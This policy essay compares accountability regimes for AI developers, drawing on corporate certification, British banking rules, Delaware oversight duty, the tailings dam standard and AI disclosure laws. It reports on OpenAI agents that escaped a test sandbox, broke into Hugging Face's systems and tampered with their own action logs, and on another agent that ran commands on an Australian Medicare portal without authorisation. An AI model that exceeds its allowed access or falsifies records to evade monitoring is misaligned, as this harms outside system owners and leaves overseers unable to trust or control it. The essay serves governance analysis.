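After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and confirm that they have assessed the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

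Ignorance is still a defence to the criminal charge. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a $2.7 billion fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A separate, stricter provision on pay lets the Securities and Exchange Commission take back a year of the two officers' bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, even when somebody else was to blame.

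A similar certificate for AI would have to be specific, because a general statement such as "our models are safe" would be almost impossible to prove false. Accounting standards define a misstatement, but there is no agreed definition of adequate containment for a model. An executive could reasonably certify that test machines had no route to the internet on a given date, or that staff had resolved every alert.

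### Named managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission on banking found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires regulators to approve the people who hold specified senior posts. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that the statements leave no gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if they prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A separate offence, for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison.

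The case most relevant to AI involved the bank TSB, which moved its customers' records to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many of its 5.2 million customers lost access to their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was responsible for managing the supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined him £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An AI executive would be in much the same position if an outside partner ran the test environment, as one did in Anthropic's accidental break-ins.

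### Directors who ignore warnings

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware directors are rarely liable for poor business decisions, but *In re Caremark* (1996) recognised a duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to a victim such as Hugging Face.

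Plaintiffs have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving negligence, and courts dismissed most of these suits early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such suits could succeed. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, and its minutes did not mention the bad test results that managers had received. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

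Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court confirmed that officers also have a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own areas.

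Containing a dangerous model is arguably as critical to a frontier developer as clean equipment is to an ice-cream maker. But a developer with a board safety committee has made some effort to oversee safety, so shareholders would have to show that its directors deliberately ignored warnings.

### What mining companies did after Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed, killing 270 people. It held tailings, the wet, finely crushed rock left after a mine extracts the metal. The dam had been out of use since 2016, when the mine's owner, Vale, stopped adding tailings. Its builders had raised it in stages, each resting partly on the tailings behind the previous one. An expert panel found that the tailings had suddenly lost their strength and flowed like a liquid, and that the dam had shown no visible signs of distress beforehand.

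The inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months earlier. In 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman. A court dropped the case against him in 2024 and prosecutors appealed. By the end of 2025, almost seven years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone.

The mining industry's main international council, the UN Environment Programme and a network of investors responded with the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020). Its 77 requirements cover a dam from planning to closure and beyond. Each company must appoint at least one accountable executive, who answers directly to the chief executive for the safety of its dams and can delegate tasks but not accountability. The executive must also communicate regularly with the board, which must document how it holds the executive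 to account.

An engineer of record, usually an outside engineering firm, confirms that the design, construction and closure of the dam are sound. Independent experts also review its safety. The dams that could do the most harm must have a full safety review at least every five years, and the same contractor may not carry out two in a row. The company must publish the main risks, a summary of the review findings and confirmation that it can afford to close the dam.

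Some old dams cannot meet modern design criteria at a practical cost. The accountable executive must then approve and document measures to make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, which makes a named person responsible for the decision to accept that risk.

Evidence on compliance is limited. Members of the mining council promised to meet the standard by August 2023 for the dams whose collapse could do the most harm, and by August 2025 for the rest. Companies have mostly assessed themselves, and the Global Tailings Management Institute, which is meant to oversee independent audits, opened only in 2025. Many mining companies do not belong to the council and never made the promise. Large collapses are also so rare that six years is too short to tell whether the standard has prevented any.

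Disclosure has produced more useful evidence. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, investors asked mining companies for details of their dams. *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,743 facilities and found that about 10 per cent had a history of stability problems, as did 18 per cent of active dams built the same way as Brumadinho's.

A frontier developer could easily appoint an accountable executive, because it controls its own tests and hosted models. Finding an engineer of record would be harder. Dam engineers have recognised qualifications and established ways to calculate a margin of safety, whereas nobody licenses engineers to approve an AI sandbox. The dam standard also has no legal penalties of its own. An executive who neglects a dam might lose his job, but whether he broke the law depends on the country.

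### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is as poor a fit for the managers who ran the July tests as it is for OpenAI. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not rely on the current law for such incidents. Prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

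Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks developers can no longer plead ignorance, because agents have now broken into outside systems several times. Another break-in would be foreseeable, as he says, but running a test that might lead to one is closer to recklessness (ignoring a known risk) than to knowing about a particular intrusion.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the bill sets separate tests for operators, who run agents, and developers, who make them. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards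 in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block operators or developers from committing hacking offences.

"Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, so a developer might commit a crime through carelessness alone. Hawley had described a narrower rule in a newspaper article two days earlier. According to MeriTalk, that rule would let prosecutors charge only companies that "know their agents are capable of criminal conduct". The difference would matter for a smaller developer that had never tested its agents for hacking ability, but it would matter little for OpenAI, which was measuring that ability in July.

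Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". But the announced tests apply to developers and operators, which are usually companies and so cannot go to prison. Unless the final text names officers or courts extend the *Park* doctrine to it, prosecutors would have to show that an executive took part in the offence or helped commit it. The bill could also expose a business that only uses agents to prosecution. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term might decide who pays a civil claim, but it cannot transfer the provider's criminal guilt to a customer.

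The bill's prospects are poor. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed competition with China at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement. Altman had declined an invitation to the hearing. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators introduced the bill, but Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Like the AI LEAD Act, it would lapse unless Congress passed it by early January 2027.

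### The White House accord

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

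Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls should monitor models during training and use, and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test.

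Nobody can enforce these promises under the accord itself. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Like the tailings standard, the accord includes outside review and board oversight, but it does not designate an accountable executive, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

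The accord could still affect directors' liability under Delaware law. If an auditor reported to the board committee that a sandbox was leaking and the directors did nothing, shareholders would have written evidence that the directors had been warned. If a company signed the accord but never set up the committee, shareholders could argue that its directors had made no real effort at oversight. Congress could also make the accord's promises legally binding. Crowell & Moring reports that a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles.

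### Safety officers and the people who can overrule them

Some developers already name a responsible person or post in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* created a Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or someone he designates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, committing the companies that sign it to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, including senior management.

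A company can reorganise posts that exist only in its own policies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk among senior staff in separate teams. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains. Splitting the work need not weaken accountability if one person is responsible for each hazard. However, a hacking test in a faulty sandbox could fall under cyber risk, research or infrastructure, and British regulators would expect a bank to decide in advance who was responsible in such a case.

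A safety officer's independence also depends on who can dismiss the people above him. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board, but thezvi reports that the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes and, together with employees, can overrule the trust. Kaplan, a founder, has more influence than an outside appointee would, but his fellow founders are also the people best placed to remove him. OpenAI's directors answer to a nonprofit foundation, whose safety committee can halt a model's release under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

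Directors of a founder-controlled company still have a duty of oversight, and outside shareholders can still sue on the company's behalf. But those shareholders cannot vote out managers they no longer trust, so a regulator's power to fine or ban an executive would be more useful there than at a company with dispersed owners.

### Whether personal liability changes conduct

Punishing executives only after a catastrophe would have little effect, because the event is so unlikely. Suppose an executive owns 0.5 per cent of the developer in the earlier example, where a containment system costing $200 million a year would halve a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. The executive's share of the cost is $1 million a year. The system reduces the yearly chance of punishment by 0.05 percentage points, so the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $2 billion to make the system worth building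 for the executive. If an inspector had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding that the system was missing, a personal penalty of $5 million would be enough (0.2 × $5 million = $1 million).

There is good historical evidence that people take fewer risks when their own wealth is at stake. In the nineteenth century, New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks by when their managers had married. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

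Modern evidence is less clear. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers relied less on accounting estimates to boost reported profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. The Act made many other changes at the same time, so its certification requirement may not have caused either shift. Still, an AI executive who had to certify the company's own sandbox might similarly move a risky test to a partner's machines.

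About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers Regime said that it had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to tell their regulator this. None of these studies measures the effect of personal liability on rare catastrophes, but the banking history makes it more plausible that executives would spend money on a precaution if they could lose their own money by neglecting it.

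### Indemnities, scapegoats and reluctant executives

Critics of personal liability point out that companies and their insurers usually pay. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had personally paid damages or settlements. The Boeing settlement followed the usual pattern. Legislators can prevent this, at least for fines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay or insure against the fines it imposes on their staff. Executives and directors also cannot pass a prison sentence or an industry ban on to an insurer.

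A company might also give responsibility to someone too junior to stop a dangerous project, then blame that person when it fails. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff shows how difficult it can be for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissals, and that OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal memo. The dismissed staff had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. This does not show that OpenAI blamed them unfairly, but a public record of who controlled the tests would have made that easier to judge. Legislators could require a company to register in advance the person who controls its tests, and to give that person the power to stop a test and direct access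 to the board, as the tailings standard broadly does.

Software can also become a scapegoat. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" distracts investigators from the test environment and the managers who approved it. Investigators need to understand how the models behaved, but their behavior does not explain why the tests resumed.

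If a rule punishes executives only for what they knew, they may also avoid learning about problems. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. Such emails are useful to prosecutors, so a badly designed law could lead managers to discourage employees from sending them.

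Rules that punish a failure to find out are less vulnerable to executives deliberately staying uninformed. John Park's staff had told him they were handling the rodents, and the Supreme Court did not accept that as an excuse. The British regime asks whether a manager took reasonable steps, which normally include checking. The tailings standard also requires scheduled contact between the accountable executive and the engineer of record, so a long gap in contact would itself be a breach.

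Finally, personal liability may drive away capable people. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) studied a change in Indian law that increased directors' exposure and found evidence that it deterred people from serving. Frontier developers can pay their executives enough to offset some of this risk, and a duty to take reasonable steps protects anyone who does the job well. The *Park* standard is harsher, since an executive could face prison for a danger that the best available methods would not have revealed. That could discourage the careful people a developer needs. For AI, the British standard seems better, with criminal penalties for recklessness or concealment.

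### Who would have answered for the July tests

No American law required OpenAI to register the person responsible for its test environment. The likely candidates below are therefore based on job titles, and an investigation might clear any of them. Each rule would need a new AI statute, except Delaware's duty of oversight, which already applies.

| Rule | Who would probably have answered | What would decide the case |
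|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer | Mark Chen, the chief research officer, or Altman | Whether he had the power to keep the tests off |
| Signed certificate | Altman and the executive who signed for testing | Whether they knew the certificate was false |
| Senior Managers Regime | The manager whose statement covered test environments | Whether that manager took reasonable steps |
| Delaware oversight duty | The directors, and officers within their own areas | Whether they ignored warnings in bad faith |
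| Tailings standard | An accountable executive reporting to Altman | Whether the executive approved the restart and recorded why |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | OpenAI, and any executive who took part in the offence | Whether the safeguards were reasonable |

The responsible officer rule would reach the most senior people. Altman would find it hard to claim he had no power to stop an internal test, even if no one had told him about it. Chen's position would depend on whether his authority covered the shared service and the sandbox as well as the research.

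A certificate would have protected Altman unless he had heard about the agents' behaviour. If he had signed a quarterly certificate on 30 June, before staff found agents in control of the shared service, prosecutors would have had to rely on what he knew about the earlier warnings, including the employees' emails. The Delaware claim would also depend on which of these warnings reached the board. Any damages might be small, since directors owe compensation for the company's losses, not Hugging Face's.

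British regulators would have looked at OpenAI's precautions. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in The Western Journal's *Tech Giant Details How Its AI Went Haywire*, the monitoring system OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If that system was available in July, the responsible manager would have to explain why nobody had switched it on for a hacking test with reduced safeguards. If OpenAI built it afterwards, the manager would have a better defence, but would still have to explain why the tests restarted.

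Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, OpenAI would have been both the developer and the operator. Its own test scores would show that it knew the agents could hack, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. Prosecutors could charge the person who approved the restart only if they could connect that decision to the offence.

Under the tailings standard, a named executive would have had to decide whether to restart before anyone was hurt. On 7 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, that executive would have had to hear from the engineer who had checked the repairs and then accept the remaining risk in writing.

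## What developers must tell the public and regulators

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish some of what they know about their models' dangers and to report some of it privately to the state. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

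The American laws grew out of a stricter bill that failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what Wiener gave up in the final version: audits starting in 2030, fines of up to $10 million, and public disclosure of the risks from models that developers use internally.

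### The four laws compared

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both laws.

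The EU's AI Act sets broader duties, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details for companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The deadlines in the last column come from the code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
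| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit reports | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed |
| What only officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
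| Outside checks | None required | None required | Independent audit every year | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Penalties and private suits | Up to $1 million per violation; no private suits over disclosure | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no private suits | Civil penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; no private suits under the Act |

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. California's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

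National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that victims cannot sue over a breach of the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, reports the same of New York's rules. But SB 53 leaves other legal rights intact, so a victim suing for negligence could point to the developer's published framework and show that the company had ignored it.

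New York's law may be more adaptable than California's. It creates an office with the power to make rules within the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, and the legislature has to enact them.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

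SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model, meaning when it makes the model available for others to use. A research prototype that never leaves the company, such as OpenAI's prototype in the July tests, doesn't trigger that duty. But every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including such prototypes. The developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing.

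"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The developer's public framework must explain how the developer assesses these risks when it uses its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, but only officials receive a summary of the results.

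Suppose OpenAI's summary for the second quarter of 2026 was due on 30 June. Its staff had already seen the first isolation failures in the test environment by then, so the state would have learned of them from a frank summary ten days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

But SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to mention any of this. A developer must summarise the risk assessments it has carried out, but the law sets no standard for them. The company could truthfully report that it considered the chance of a catastrophe low and leave out the failures. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

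The Office of Emergency Services also has little power to act on a summary. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports, but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries and gives it no power to demand the full assessment or stop a test. Only staff who need the information may see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but the provision allowing this doesn't mention summaries.

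Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the system works. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state could make the summaries more useful by requiring each one to list every containment failure since the last and giving the office the right to see the underlying records. Even so, a quarterly report would be too slow for fast-moving events. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems two days later.

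Illinois will require similar summaries, which will go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). New York has a confidential channel for them too. The EU's duties cover a model's whole life, including training, but apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release may fall outside them.

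### Which incidents a developer must report

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

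The fourth does not require anyone to be hurt. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it cites it as one reason no report was required.

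OpenAI's agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, so the fourth category arguably applied. The dispute would then be whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings on the agents' behaviour. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

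Drafting a better definition is difficult. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the experts Newsom convened after his veto warned that "adverse events" would be hard to define and that governments might lack the staff to monitor reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

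A reporting rule could avoid some of this by making the unauthorised act itself reportable. It is easier to determine whether an agent entered a stranger's computer than whether the entry raised the risk of catastrophe. Officials would receive many trivial reports, but they could sort them by seriousness.

### OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

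The agent got the portal's server to run commands sent through its public interface, without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

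OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

The notice was an email to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency that runs the portal looked at it for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another week. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government would also investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

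SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it probably did not require a report. Nobody was hurt, and although the agent evaded the portal's controls, there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in much the same way, so their laws probably would not have required a report either.

The EU's code comes closest, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that reading a list of files was not a serious breach, that the agent was not a model on the European market, or that an incident in Australia was outside the EU's jurisdiction.

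Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but in this case that organisation did not know it had been hacked. OpenAI may therefore have had no legal duty to tell anyone. It deserves some credit for searching its old records and reporting what it found, but Australia depended entirely on its willingness to do so.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

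The table shows the deadlines OpenAI would have faced if all these laws had been in force and had covered the incident. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, and the table assumes OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August. For comparison, it also shows when the deadlines would have fallen if they had run from when the agent got in.

| Rule | Deadline from discovery | Deadline from access |
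|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | 22 June |
| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 June |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 4 July |

The strictest of these deadlines would have brought the notice forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found out. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten the delay by 12 days at most, so legislators competing over the length of the deadline are addressing the smaller part of the delay.

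A deadline that runs from discovery also rewards a company for not looking. If OpenAI had never reviewed its old test runs, no deadline would have started. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that SB 53 does not define "discover". The deadline might start running when an engineer first sees a suspicious log, or weeks later when the legal department agrees on what the log means.

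Counting the reporting deadline from the time of access would punish companies for missing a deadline they could not have known about. A better model is the discovery rule for late claims, which counts time from when a person knew or should have known of the harm. Legislators could apply it to developers and add a duty to search the logs of unsafeguarded agents within, say, seven days of each run. A developer that skipped the search would be in breach even if it never found an incident. Developers could not review billions of runs by hand, but software could flag those in which an agent kept trying after a website had blocked it.

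Even a prompt report under these laws would have gone to state officials in California, New York or Illinois, or to EU officials in Brussels. None of the incident rules clearly requires a developer to tell the owner of the hacked system. The closest SB 53 comes is requiring the developer to alert an authority with jurisdiction, possibly a foreign one, when death or serious injury is imminent.

### Bhopal and the right to know

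Chemical companies faced similar demands after the disaster at Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The gas killed thousands of people. Many of the plant's neighbours did not know what it stored, and local doctors had little information about how to treat them. In August 1985, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital.

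Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required plants to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they held. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of how much of each listed chemical every covered plant releases into the air, water and land. A plant has to report if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and passes a yearly threshold. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in other ways.

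The inventory set no limits on pollution, so its effect had to come from neighbours, journalists, customers and investors who read the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the Environmental Protection Agency released the first figures in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

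Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by almost half. Supporters of disclosure often cite this fall, but it is hard to tell how much of it disclosure caused. Every large plant in the covered industries had to report, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could also have reduced releases.

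The measurements are also doubtful. The law lets plants estimate their releases and does not require them to install monitors. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the companies' figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported did not always appear in the readings.

The reporting thresholds can also make emissions appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent, of which 4,000 evaporate. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, of which 3,800 evaporate. It no longer has to report, so its reported emissions fall from 4,000 pounds to zero, although its actual emissions fell by only 200. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, calculated that this effect could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline reported in Massachusetts.

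Better evidence comes from drinking water, which suppliers had to test by standard methods. From 1998, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and legal violations, but only the larger ones had to mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared larger and smaller suppliers in Massachusetts and found that having to mail the reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

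OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but nobody has defined a loss of control, so another developer's count could mean something different. A developer that checks more of its logs will also tend to appear more dangerous. Suppose one developer checks all its logs and reports 80 incidents, while another checks 1 per cent of its logs and reports three. If that sample is typical, the second developer has had about 300. To compare them, regulators would need both to publish a rate, such as unauthorised actions per million hours of agent activity, and the share of logs they examined.

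### Why worst-case scenarios went into reading rooms

The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments went further than the inventory by covering possible future accidents. A plant that holds more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances must file a Risk Management Plan with the EPA and update it at least every five years. The plan covers the plant's accidents over the past five years, its precautions and its emergency arrangements. It also describes a worst case, usually the loss of everything in the largest tank, including how far the danger would reach and how many people live within that distance.

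The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA had intended to put them all on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. The EPA agreed to hold back the worst-case sections, but anyone could still request them under freedom of information law and post them online until Congress removed that right in August 1999.

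Under a compromise reached in 2000, members of the public may read the worst-case sections on paper in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month. They must show identification, and they can take notes but not make copies. Local emergency planners have fuller access.

People who live beside a chlorine tank can use this information to plan an escape route or oppose an expansion, so keeping it secret harms them. Terrorists gain most from comparing thousands of plants at once. The reading rooms make that comparison slow but still let a determined neighbour look up a nearby plant.

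Publishing tests of dangerous AI capabilities raises a similar conflict between informing the public and helping criminals. A model's dangers aren't confined to one neighbourhood, so few people could use the details of a weapons-capability test to protect themselves, but a criminal could use the successful prompts or attack steps directly. Even stating that one model is far better than others at designing pathogens helps thieves decide which weights to steal, though legislators and customers also need this information.

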